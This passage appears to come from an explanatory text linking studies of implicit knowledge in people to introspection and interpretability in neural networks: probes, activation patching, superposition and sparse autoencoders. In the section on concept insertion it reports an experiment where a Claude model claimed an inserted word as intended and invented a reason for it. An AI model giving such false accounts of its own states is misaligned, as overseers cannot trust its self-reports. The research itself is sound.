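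Relearning would be quicker because the surviving weights are already partway to the values they need. Suppose a face turns on ten input units, each connected to the unit for its correct name by a weight of 0.8. With a bias of −4, the name unit's activation is 0.98. If damage destroys six of the ten input units, the activation falls to 0.31, too low to produce the name. To restore it to 0.90, each surviving weight has to rise from 0.8 to 1.55. To learn a wrong name, with weights that start at zero, the network would need about twice as much change in each weight.

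Burton, Young and colleagues, in *Understanding covert recognition*, had already explained such results with local units. Their model has one unit for each known face and another for each person, and they weakened the connections between them. A familiar face then activated its person unit too weakly for overt recognition but strongly enough to affect responses to related names. This model and the distributed one both rely on graded activation, so covert recognition is evidence that representations are graded, but not that they are distributed.

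Young and Burton (1999), in *Simulating face recognition*, compared the two models and criticised the distributed one for reproducing only the data Farah and colleagues had built it to reproduce. They found that the local model usually coped with tests beyond its original scope. O'Reilly and Farah published a reply the same year. The disagreement depends partly on the purpose of the distributed model. A defender can say that it only had to show that damage to a recognition system can produce covert recognition, and that it need not be a good general model of how people recognise faces to do so. Showing that this is possible does not establish that such damage produced covert recognition in the patients.

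If patients have weak traces of familiar faces, they might do slightly better than chance at picking the familiar face from a pair. Researchers had generally reported that patients could not do this, but *Viewpoint* (Stone and Valentine, 2003) collected the results of ten patients with severe prosopagnosia and found that nine had scored above 50 per cent. The average was 55.5 per cent (p < .04, one-tailed).

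Neither model clearly reproduces this result. In the local model, a decision cannot draw on activation below the recognition threshold. Farah and colleagues had suggested that a network could detect familiar faces by settling on them faster. But at some levels of damage, their network settled about equally fast on familiar and unfamiliar faces, even though it still showed other signs of covert recognition.

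The wording of the question can also matter. In one experiment that Stone and Valentine describe, a patient studied a set of faces and later saw each one paired with a face they had not studied. The patient chose the studied face about 70 per cent of the time when asked which face they preferred, but only 53 per cent of the time when asked which one they had studied.

The two models also differ on where the damage is. Farah and colleagues' model implies that patients' early perception of faces is impaired, whereas Burton and colleagues' local model leaves it intact. One patient's brain recordings differed between matching and non-matching faces as early as healthy people's did, which seems to favour the local model. However, Stone and Valentine point out that the recordings were unusual in other ways, so the patient's early perception may not have been normal.

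### Knowing a rule and breaking it

Babies who can retrieve a hidden toy still perseverate, reaching for the first hiding place after watching someone hide the toy in a second place. If the error comes from a fading active trace competing with a latent habit, as described earlier, it should become more likely after a delay. Diamond found that babies younger than seven and a half months make the error after less than two seconds, while one-year-olds can wait more than ten seconds without making it. Babies occasionally look at the right place while reaching for the wrong one.

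Diamond argued that babies make the error because they cannot inhibit a reach that has brought them a reward. But they also make it when they have only watched the toy appear at the first place and never retrieved it there. In another study, babies who could see the toy still sometimes reached for the wrong place, but they were as likely to choose a third place as the one where they had found it before. Babies therefore seem to favour the old place only when they have to remember the new one.

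Three-year-olds can appear to know a rule without being able to follow it. In a task that Philip Zelazo and colleagues developed, children sort cards by colour and are then told to sort them by shape. Many keep sorting by colour, even though they answer correctly when the experimenter asks where the trucks go in the shape game.

Munakata and Benjamin Yerys argued in 2001 that the question is easier than the sorting because a card with a red truck on it brings the two rules into conflict, while a question about trucks does not mention colour. Suppose the habit of sorting by colour adds 2 to the net input for one tray, and the new rule adds 1.5 for the other. The card then gives the wrong tray more input, 2 against 1.5, but the simple question gives the right tray 1.5 and the wrong tray 0. Munakata and Yerys therefore asked where the red trucks go in the shape game, so that the question contained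 the same conflict as the card. The children now did about as badly on the questions as on the sorting.

Mentioning the colour should not have made the children's answers worse if knowing and doing always relied on separate systems. The result is weaker evidence against Zelazo's explanation, in which three-year-olds cannot yet reflect on two rules and choose between them, because answering a question that contains a conflict may require that reflection too. But it shows that a difference in results between two tests may come from the tests themselves. An experimenter has to rule this out before concluding that a child, or a language model, knows more than it acts on.

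### Whether strength explains anything

Explanations based on strength can easily become circular. If babies look longer but do not reach, a researcher can say that their representation is strong enough for looking but too weak for reaching. But if the failure to reach is the only evidence of weakness, this merely redescribes the result. Munakata and colleagues make a similar complaint about their rivals, who can always attribute a failure to limited memory or attention without saying how these develop. A researcher can avoid the problem by changing something that should affect strength and predicting what will happen.

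In *Familiarity Breeds Searching*, Shinskey and Munakata varied how familiar an object was. They let 24 seven-month-olds reach for a clay object repeatedly, usually until the babies lost interest. They then presented either that object or a new one, and on half of the trials they turned off the light before the babies could reach. Babies normally prefer new things, but Shinskey and Munakata predicted that in the dark the babies would search more for the familiar object, because they had a stronger representation of it.

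| | New object | Familiar object |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 88% | 39% |
| Light off | 20% | 32% |

Turning off the light reduced the share of trials on which the babies reached by 68 percentage points for new objects and by only 7 for the familiar one. The babies had shown less interest in the familiar object, so interest cannot explain why they searched for it more.

This is good evidence that experience with an object affects whether babies search for it. But Shinskey and Munakata did not measure the strength of the representation. They note that new objects may take more effort to remember, which could be either a rival explanation or another way of describing weak representations. The babies also had more practice reaching for the familiar object, which may have strengthened the response itself.

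The experiment partly answers one of Spelke's objections. She had complained that researchers infer learning whenever behaviour changes with age, when they should show that different experiences lead to different knowledge. Shinskey and Munakata varied the babies' experience, but only with a particular object, so their result does not show how babies come to expect hidden objects in general to persist.

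Spelke reports another surprising prediction by Munakata. If a visible screen competes with the representation of the toy behind it, turning off the light as the toy disappears should help babies reach for it, because they will no longer see the screen. Six-month-olds did not reach often in any condition, but they reached more when the light went off as the toy passed behind a screen than when the screen alone hid it. They reached about as often with both the screen and darkness as with darkness alone.

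The difficulty of reaching does not by itself explain this result, because the required action is the same with the light on or off. Attention could still explain it, since a visible screen may be distracting. Spelke suggests that older children can strengthen a representation by choosing to attend to it. On that view, attention helps determine a representation's strength, so the explanations based on attention and strength are compatible.

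If all the tests draw on a single representation and differ only in how strong it must be, they should have a consistent order of difficulty. A baby who retrieved hidden toys but never looked longer at impossible events would be hard to explain on this account, provided that both tests were reliable. But some people with face-recognition problems do worse with familiar faces, and others do worse with unfamiliar ones. Stone and Valentine caution that researchers use different tasks for the two kinds of face, so these patterns do not prove that separate systems are involved.

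Direct measurement would be better still. Researchers have recorded neurons in the temporal and prefrontal cortex of monkeys that keep firing while the animal remembers something it can no longer see, but nobody took such recordings from the babies in these experiments. In an artificial network, a researcher can measure a trace before the network produces any output, then change the trace and see whether the output changes as predicted. Measuring only the trace's size is not enough, because its effects also depend on the weights it passes through.

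## When knowledge is available to the system that has it

Many people who type without looking cannot say which letter lies to the right of F. Their fingers find G whenever a word contains it, but they can use this knowledge only while typing. In 1993 the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith described such knowledge as *in* a system without being *for* it. Typists can make the knowledge available for other purposes by watching their own fingers and drawing the keyboard. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that genuine thinkers repeatedly redescribe what they know in this way, so that a special-purpose procedure becomes "a data structure available to other parts of the system".

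Cleeremans (2014), in *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*, considers what it would take for knowledge in a neural network to be available to the network itself. A pattern that works as a face detector is in the network but not available to it, because the network can use the pattern only for the task it learned. The same is true of the nationality unit in Hinton's family trees network. Every hidden layer redescribes its input in some sense, but Cleeremans has in mind a redescription outside the causal chain from input to response.

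Cleeremans argues that classical theories cannot explain unconscious knowledge because a stored rule has no effect until something reads it. But even if awareness requires access, access may occur without awareness, for instance when one procedure reads a rule that the procedure for speaking never receives. A classical theorist might compare unconscious knowledge to compiled code, which has already been translated into machine instructions. Cleeremans has a stronger reply to this comparison. Programmers write readable code before they compile it, so the comparison implies that all unconscious knowledge was once conscious, yet people are sensitive to spelling regularities that nobody ever made explicit.

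### Four ways to remain implicit

Cleeremans holds that a representation must be of high quality to become conscious, but that high quality is not enough. His examples include blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they cannot see, and inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because they are attending to something else. He thinks such cases show that even a strong representation can stay out of awareness. They would be more convincing if someone had independently measured how strong the representations were. If attention strengthens a representation, as Spelke suggested, an object that people failed to notice may have been only weakly represented.

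On this account, knowledge can remain implicit in four ways. It may exist only in the weights, which the rest of the system cannot read. It may take the form of an activation pattern that is too weak, too brief or too similar to its neighbours. The pattern may be good enough, but the system may have no metarepresentation of it, that is, no other representation that is about the pattern. Finally, the pattern may be so strong that the system can no longer stop it from taking effect. Cleeremans doubts that this last kind of knowledge is truly unconscious, because people can usually attend to a habit if they need to, as when they pay attention to their walking after a stumble.

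The psychologists Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner distinguished several levels of representation to show what a metarepresentation might add. A system can represent the property *yellow* without representing what is yellow. It can also represent that a flower is yellow, and then that this is a fact and not merely a belief. It represents its own attitude only at the last level, as in *I know that the flower is yellow*. A hidden unit that responds to yellow things reaches only the first level, however strongly it responds.

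### Networks that bet on other networks

Cleeremans's fuller theory, the radical plasticity thesis, holds that a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations of the world. The system acquires these metarepresentations by the same kind of learning as its other representations, and they need not be conscious. They may indicate whether the system knows, hopes, fears or regrets something. Cleeremans adds that the system must care what happens to it. A camera pointed at a red patch has no experience of red, partly because no colour makes any difference to it.

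One objection is that if nothing about a first representation makes it conscious, adding a second unconscious representation should not make it conscious either. Cleeremans replies that metarepresentations are special because they are about the system's own states. This may explain how a system could know that it knows something, but it less clearly explains why knowing should feel like anything.

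Cleeremans and his colleagues built pairs of networks to show how a system might learn about its own states. In one model, the first network learned to recognise the digits 0 to 9 from seven input units, which represented each digit's shape on a digital watch. Its 100 hidden units also fed a second network, which had another 100 hidden units and two outputs, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. The second network learned to bet high when the first had identified the digit correctly and low when it had not. The two networks learned at the same time, over 200 passes through the digits, and the modellers averaged the results of ten such pairs.

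The first network improved steadily until it made no mistakes. The second began well because the first was nearly always wrong, so a low bet was usually the correct one. Its bets then got worse, fell to chance around the 40th pass, and improved again. Cleeremans compares the networks' state at that point to that of a person who answers well above chance but claims to be guessing.

This curve is weak evidence that the second network learned to distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the first network is right on a share *p* of trials, always betting low will be correct on 1 − *p* of them, and always betting high will be correct on *p*. A second network that always bets low until *p* reaches one half, and always bets high after that, will start with a score of 90 per cent, fall to 50 and rise to 100, although its bets never depend on the particular answer. A better test would compare bets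 on right and wrong answers at the same stage of training. When the modellers made the second network learn a million times more slowly, it still showed a weaker version of the curve.

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans used similar pairs of networks to reproduce human data from three tasks. In one, the Iowa gambling task, people draw cards from four decks, two of which offer large wins but lose money in the long run. People usually start choosing the better decks well before they start betting sensibly on their choices. If the experimenter asks them specific questions about their strategy, their bets follow their choices more closely. The modellers reproduced both results by changing only how fast the second network learned.

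For the other two tasks, blindsight and learning an artificial grammar, they used a different design, in which the first network tried to reproduce its own input and the second bet based on the difference between the input and the reproduction. Only this design meets Cleeremans's condition that the redescription be outside the first network's causal chain. He acknowledges that, in both designs, the second network cannot influence the first while it works. The pair can therefore judge its own performance but cannot use that judgement to change its answer.

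### Testing access through control

Psychologists disagree about how to test whether a person is aware of having learned something. Fu, Fu and Dienes explain in *Implicit sequence learning and conscious awareness* (2007) that some treat any ability to tell old material from new as conscious knowledge. Others call knowledge conscious only if people can report having it, but a cautious person may claim to be guessing while suspecting the right answer. Larry Jacoby suggested testing control instead, because people who are aware of what they have learned should be able to use it or withhold it on request.

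Destrebecqz and Cleeremans used this method in the experiment described earlier, in which half the participants had a 250-millisecond pause before each stimulus and half had none. Each of 24 students responded 1,440 times to a stimulus in one of four positions. The positions repeated a sequence of twelve, such as 3-4-2-3-1-2-1-4-3-2-4-1, in which the next position depends on the previous two. For example, 2 always follows 3-4 in this sequence, while 1 always follows 3-4 in the other sequence they used.

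In the 13th of 15 blocks, the experimenters switched to the other sequence to see whether the students slowed down. Afterwards they told the students there had been a pattern and asked them to produce 96 key presses that resembled it (the inclusion test), then 96 that avoided it (the exclusion test). In each test, they counted how many of the 94 overlapping groups of three presses appeared in each sequence. In a recognition test, the students rated how sure they were that they had seen each of 24 short fragments.

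| | 250 ms pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing when the sequence changed | 100 ms | 68 ms |
| Inclusion: score for trained sequence | above chance | above chance |
| Exclusion: triplets from trained sequence | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| Exclusion: triplets from other sequence | 31.8 | 31.6 |
| Rated old fragments as more familiar | yes | no |

The students could not press the same key twice in a row, so they had three choices for each press and would have produced about 31 trained triplets by chance. The group without the pause produced about six more than chance while trying to avoid them. The excess was statistically significant (p < .01, one-tailed), but small, and it comes from only 12 people.

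Someone who knew the whole sequence could have avoided every trained triplet, but the other group's score only came down to chance. That score does not rule out unconscious knowledge. Suppose a person knows three of the twelve transitions and always avoids them, while an unnoticed habit leads them to complete the other nine as trained 44 per cent of the time. If all twelve come up equally often, the overall score is 0.75 × 0.44 = 0.33, which is chance.

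Wilkinson and Shanks failed to replicate the crucial result in 2004. Without a pause, their participants produced more of the sequence when trying to produce it than when trying to avoid it, and their exclusion scores were at chance. Norman, Price and Duff also failed to replicate the result in 2006. These failures are not decisive, because the two studies had only about an 80 and a 75 per cent chance, respectively, of detecting an effect as large as the original.

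Fu and colleagues noticed that Wilkinson and Shanks had paid people for good performance on the tests and that Destrebecqz and Cleeremans had not. They trained 56 students without a pause and then offered half of them 50 yuan, more than three times the attendance fee, for doing well. In the exclusion test, the students who weren't offered the money produced more of the trained sequence than of the other one, as in the original experiment, but those who were offered it did not, as in the failed replication. Both groups had learned equally well, since nobody heard about the reward until training was over.

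The same learning can therefore look conscious or unconscious depending on how hard people try. The test assumes that being aware of knowledge would allow people to control it (Fu, Dienes and Fu, 2010). A sceptic can argue that students who withheld the sequence for money must have had access to it all along, and that the unpaid students made less effort. Even the unpaid students produced more of the sequence under inclusion than under exclusion, so they had some control. A defender of graded traces can answer that a weak trace takes effort to detect.

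Two further experiments by Fu and colleagues support the defender's view. Even with a reward, students exceeded the baseline in the exclusion test when the stimulus followed the sequence only 75 per cent of the time, and also when it did so 87.5 per cent of the time but training was shorter. Both changes should have left weaker traces, which Cleeremans and Jiménez predicted would be harder to control. In *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation*, Mong, McCabe and Clegg (2012) trained people on two sequences and added a recognition test to the method. They also reported that some of the learning acted automatically.

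### Rival accounts of awareness

Cleeremans thinks that awareness needs both quality and metarepresentation, while O'Brien and Opie think that quality is enough. In their view, every stable pattern of activity anywhere in the brain affects behaviour and forms part of experience. Cleeremans and Jiménez call this a vehicle theory because it explains experience by the properties of representations, whereas process theories explain it by what the system does with them.

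Cleeremans and Jiménez (1999) replied to O'Brien and Opie in *Stability and explicitness*, arguing that consciousness may require stability but also requires access. On their view, unstable patterns can affect behaviour without being conscious. Their 2001 account is more sympathetic to vehicle theories. They doubt that any amount of processing could turn representations without experience into experience, and suggest that the simplest elements of experience depend on the medium that carries the representations, such as living neurons. Cleeremans's later emphasis on metarepresentation moves back towards a process theory.

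The psychologists Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter deny that there are unconscious representations. They hold that mental life and consciousness coincide, and that anything else affecting behaviour is merely neural. Cleeremans and Jiménez compare the mind such views describe to that of Commander Data, the *Star Trek* android who can report almost all his internal states in detail. They object that learning about cats also changes how a person will respond to dogs, because knowledge of both depends on shared weights, and the person may not notice the change.

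Perruchet and Vinter could accept the example, since a change in weights is not a representation even by Cleeremans and Jiménez's definition. The two sides disagree about activation patterns that affect a response without reaching awareness, such as the brief, unsettled patterns in Mathis and Mozer's model. Cleeremans and Jiménez count these as representations because they play the same role as stronger patterns. Perruchet and Vinter hold that a pattern that is not part of experience is not mental, whatever role it plays. No behavioural test could settle this disagreement, because the two sides use the word "representation" differently.

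Global workspace theory makes a more testable claim. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* (Esser, Lustig and Haider, 2021) describes the theory as a competition among many specialised parts of the brain, each of which works unconsciously. The winner gains access to a workspace that broadcasts its content to the others, so the person can talk about it, remember it or plan with it. Even a strong signal usually needs attention to amplify it. Broadcasting starts with "ignition", a sudden burst of activity across much of the brain. Content either reaches the workspace or does not, so awareness should arrive suddenly, whereas on Cleeremans's account it should grow as learning improves the representation.

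### Gradual and sudden insight

In sequence-learning experiments, some people's response times fall abruptly partway through training. Esser and colleagues report that most of these people can later describe the sequence. They seem to have stopped waiting for each stimulus and started to follow a plan. Brain recordings show changes in the prefrontal cortex shortly before the drop.

A slow learning process can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, as the self-exciting unit described earlier does when its starting activation crosses 0.5. Esser and colleagues accept this, so their case against gradual strengthening relies mainly on experiments in which people had the same amount of practice but different chances of noticing something odd about their own behaviour.

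One explanation of these experiments is the unexpected event hypothesis. On this account, people notice that they are responding more quickly or smoothly than they should, but they do not become aware of the trace that made them faster. They look for a reason and may then discover the sequence by deliberate search. In one experiment, people who trained on one sequence and then switched to a new one gained more explicit knowledge than people who had the same amount of training on a single sequence, perhaps because they noticed that they had slowed down. In another, people gained more explicit knowledge when regular and random trials came in separate short blocks than when the trials were mixed, although the number of regular trials was the same.

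Two results are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the original trace simply becomes conscious. When experimenters gave people a simple explanation for why they had responded too early, such as a lapse of attention, the early responses no longer led to more explicit knowledge. After an unexpected event, people learned a new sequence as well as the one they had practised. If awareness came from strengthening the old trace, the practised sequence should have had an advantage.

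Esser and colleagues assume that equal practice leaves equally strong traces, but nobody measured the traces' strength. Regular trials in an unbroken run may leave a stronger trace than the same number scattered among random ones, because each position depends on the two before it. The result with separate blocks could therefore fit either account. The effect of offering people another explanation for their behaviour is harder to attribute to strength, since it came from what they believed about that behaviour.

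The hypothesis also suggests another reading of the experiment with the pause. Whatever its effect on the traces, the pause gave the students time to press a key before the next stimulus appeared. They may have noticed that they were anticipating the stimulus and worked out why. Hilde Haider and Peter Frensch varied the pause because it allows such early responses, and found more explicit knowledge when the task permitted them.

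Ryan Scott and Zoltán Dienes offer a compromise that separates judgement knowledge, which is knowing that an answer is right, from structural knowledge, which is knowing the rule behind it. Judgement knowledge could grow gradually as a person finds that familiar-looking answers tend to be correct, while structural knowledge requires a separate process that tests hypotheses. The betting networks model only judgement knowledge. Even if the second network bet perfectly, it would have no description of the sequence, grammar or set of digits that the first network had learned.

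### Inserting a concept into a language model

Experimenters who study people can only try to influence how strong a trace is. In a language model they can set it. Jack Lindsey did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To find a pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations in response to a request about bread and subtracted the average for requests about other things. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations at one layer inserts the concept:

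h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's own activation pattern, v is the concept's pattern, and α sets how strongly v is added without changing v's direction.

Lindsey told the model that researchers could insert thoughts into it, then asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an insertion and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It almost never reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. Weak insertions usually went unreported, and very strong ones tended to make the model give confused answers or talk about the concept itself. Detection therefore rose and then fell as strength increased, much as control does in Cleeremans and Jiménez's graph. The reason may be different, because a very large addition can disrupt the processing needed to report it.

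This result avoids the problem with the betting networks. A model that always denied noticing anything would be right on every trial without an insertion and wrong on every trial with one. Claude reported an insertion almost exclusively on trials that had one, so its reports depended on its internal state and not just on a general tendency to say yes or no.

The correct names are less informative, because inserting the pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any answer, just as a weak trace makes a response more likely without any access to the trace. Claude sometimes reported an insertion before writing anything about the concept, which is more telling because it could not have inferred the insertion from its own words. Some later part of the network must have responded to the altered activations in a way that affected the report, but that part need not represent the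 concept. A general response to unusual activity could produce the "yes", and the direct effect of the pattern could then supply the name.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey had also inserted the word's pattern into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal states as well as on the text. Accepting the word was still a mistake, because Lindsey had chosen it, so a system can have some access to its states and still give a false account of what they did.

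Lindsey also asked models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated subject, such as aquariums. The pattern for the subject was strongest when models were told to think about it, weaker when they were told not to, and weakest when the instructions did not mention it. This resembles the inclusion and exclusion tests, except that both instructions contained the word for the subject, so some of the activity that remained when models were told not to think about it may have come simply from processing the word.

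All these experiments concern what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if the system can use its content to control reasoning and action. Block distinguishes this from phenomenal consciousness, which a state has if there is something it is like to be in it. Claude's reports are evidence of limited and unreliable access to some of its activation patterns. They are much weaker evidence about experience, partly because language models learn from a lot of text in which people describe their thoughts, and can produce such descriptions whether or not they have experiences.

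Even if detection were perfect, the theories would also disagree about what the results mean. If stability were enough for experience in any medium, a stable pattern would count whether or not the model noticed or reported it. If experience depends on living neurons, as Cleeremans and Jiménez suggested it might, no pattern in a language model would count. A global workspace theorist would mainly want to know whether the inserted concept becomes available throughout the model, which a single kind of report cannot establish. Cleeremans would ask how the model learned about its own states and whether it cares what happens to it. In 2008 he thought no artificial system of the time could meet those conditions, and inserting a concept tests neither of them.

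## What probes and feature directions measure

Lindsey found the pattern for bread by comparing a model's activations on different requests. Researchers more often look for such patterns with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the input from a larger network's activations. An accurate probe is evidence that the activations carry information about the property, but the probe's reading does not necessarily measure how much the property matters to the network.

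### How a probe works

To build a probe for nouns, an inspector collects sentences and labels each word as a noun or not. The inspector then runs the sentences through the network, keeping the network's weights fixed, and records the activation pattern h for each word at a chosen layer. A linear probe is a single logistic unit that takes h as input. Its net input is w · h + b, the dot product of its weights and the pattern plus a bias. Its activation serves as the probability that the word is a noun.

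Training the probe adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, and the inspector scores the probe on sentences left out of training. For example, weights of (3, −1) and a bias of −1.5 turn the pattern (0.9, 0.2) into 2.7 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73. This is the probe's estimate that the word is a noun, not a credence that the network holds. The weights define a direction, and the probability rises as the pattern moves along it.

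A probe with too many weights for its number of training examples can fit them whatever the activations contain. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) trained linear probes to predict the size of 26 numbers from 4,096 activations, and the probes fitted perfectly at every layer. Because a linear probe with that many weights can fit almost any 26 values, the fit could not show which layers represented size best, and Cacioli had to rely on other tests.

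Testing a probe on new sentences helps, but the same words usually appear in the training sentences too, so the probe can succeed by memorising which words are nouns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They used ELMo, an early language model, and a set of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

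| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real tags, but the largest could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence of how well ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have had higher accuracy only because word identity is easier to read from it.

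*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes entirely from the probe. If the activations identify the word, they contain what is needed to look up its random tag. The paper's own probing method scored 74 per cent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether a hidden state copied from a model's written-out reasoning would help the model recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among states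 from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which probes accurately read properties the network did not need for its task. To find out whether a network uses the information, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

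One way is to remove the information. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to a length of 1, the experimenter subtracts the part of the pattern that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

For instance, the pattern (2, 1) has a reading of 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of 0. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this method on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a probe, removed its direction, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this to remove as much of the property as linear probes could find. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

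If removing the direction leaves the output unchanged, the network may still have been using the information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that another copy of the information or another pathway may take over, much as one of Clouseau's beliefs could stand in for the other. A changed output is also ambiguous, because the removal may have damaged other information that lay partly along the same direction.

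Activation patching tests whether the information a probe finds is enough to change the network's output. The experimenter runs the network on one input that has the property and one that lacks it, then copies the component of the first run's activations along the probe's direction into the second run. If the second output shifts as though its input had the property, the network can use the copied information.

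Such tests sometimes contradict the probes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count the objects in a picture and have a separate activation pattern for each patch. In the middle layers, the patterns for patches containing objects influenced the answer, although probes could only weakly read the count from them. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from the patterns for those patches, but the patterns no longer influenced the answer. A plausible explanation is that the network had already passed the count on to the pattern it takes its answer from.

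Cacioli found a similar mismatch in language models that compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The models' activation patterns for numbers were spaced by ratio, so that 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. This spacing was clearest in the later layers, but pushing the activations there along the direction for size had only 1.2 times the effect of pushing them in random directions. In the early layers, where the spacing was weakest, it had 4.1 times the effect. The later layers may still use size in some way that a straight push does not affect.

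A direction that reads a property well can also be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose one unit's activation is a signal plus some noise, and a second unit's is the same noise alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) reads the signal perfectly because it subtracts the noise. But a change in the signal changes only the first activation. If an experimenter pushes the pattern along (1, −1), the first activation rises and the second falls by the same amount, so a later unit that adds the two will not respond. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network ignores the signal.

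*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests whether probes find directions that can be used both to read a person's birth year from the language model Llama-2-7B and to change the year the model gives. Earlier research had already found a direction that changes the year, so if a probe's direction doesn't, the failure is due to the probe. Probes trained without a penalty on large weights tended to find directions that didn't change the year.

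### More features than units

Each of these probes looks for one property, but a network represents many at once. Interpretability researchers call such properties features and often assume that each has its own direction. An activation pattern is then a sum of directions d, each multiplied by the strength x of its feature:

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …

If the directions are orthogonal and have a length of 1, the reading along d₁ is exactly x₁, whatever other features are present. A layer of 100 units has room for only 100 orthogonal directions, but for far more that are almost orthogonal. Superposition is the use of these almost orthogonal directions to represent more features than there are units.

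In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. In one example, a network had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

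Sharing works better for rare features because they seldom interfere with each other. The network's output units also set negative values to zero, so a feature has no effect on the output for the feature in the opposite direction. But features at neighbouring corners of a pentagon do interfere. They are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.31, and a feature at full strength also produces a reading of 0.31 for each neighbour.

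Suppose the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.3, so we can write them as (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.95). An inspector reports feature 1 whenever the reading along its direction is above 0.55.

| Present | Activation pattern | Reading for feature 1 | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | absent |
| Feature 2 at strength 2 | (0.6, 1.91) | 0.6 | present |
| Both | (1.1, 1.91) | 1.1 | present |

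The inspector misses feature 1 when it is present alone, where the reading is 0.5, and reports it when it is absent, where the reading is 0.6. Moving the threshold cannot fix both errors, because any threshold low enough to catch the 0.5 also catches the 0.6. A later unit that used the same reading and threshold would make the same mistakes.

Someone who knows both directions can correct for the overlap. The reading along feature 2's direction is 0.15 in the first case and 2 in the second. Subtracting 0.3 times that reading from the feature 1 reading, then dividing by 0.91 (that is, 1 − 0.3²), gives feature 1's true strength, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. A probe would learn much the same correction if its training examples included feature 2, which is another reason the best direction for reading a feature may not be the feature's own. With only two units and a third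 overlapping feature, however, there would usually be no single direction that responds to feature 1 and ignores both others.

The last row of the table shows a different confusion, because both features together give the same reading as feature 1 alone at strength 1.1. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls this "simultaneous interference", and uses "alternating interference" for the confusion one feature causes when the other is absent. If two features each appear independently in 1 per cent of inputs, exactly one of them appears in about 2 per cent and both appear in only 0.01 per cent, so rare, unrelated features cause each other little simultaneous interference.

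The claim that large language models rely on superposition is still a hypothesis. Their individual units often respond to several unrelated things, as the hypothesis predicts, but Barez and colleagues note that this can happen even when a network has enough units for all its features. They also consider the idea that features are directions useful but only approximate, because some representations do not fit it.

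### What sparse autoencoders recover

A probe can find only what its designer thought of labelling. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find a network's features without labels. It is a second network that takes an activation pattern h, calculates a strength z for each of a large set of candidate features, and tries to rebuild h by adding up their directions. Training adjusts both the directions and the rule for calculating the strengths to minimise

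‖h − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where no strength can be negative. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active for any one input, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for from the inputs that activate it most.

The penalty shrinks the measured strengths, and weak features lose proportionally more. If one feature is present at strength x and the autoencoder has its direction exactly right, the total is smallest when z = x − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a feature at strength 2 comes out as 1.8, one at 0.5 comes out as 0.3, and one at 0.2 comes out as 0. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage, for example by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features at their full strength.

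Barez and colleagues describe other ways an inactive feature can mislead. An autoencoder's feature for words that start with S may stay off for *short* because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of the general feature's direction. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

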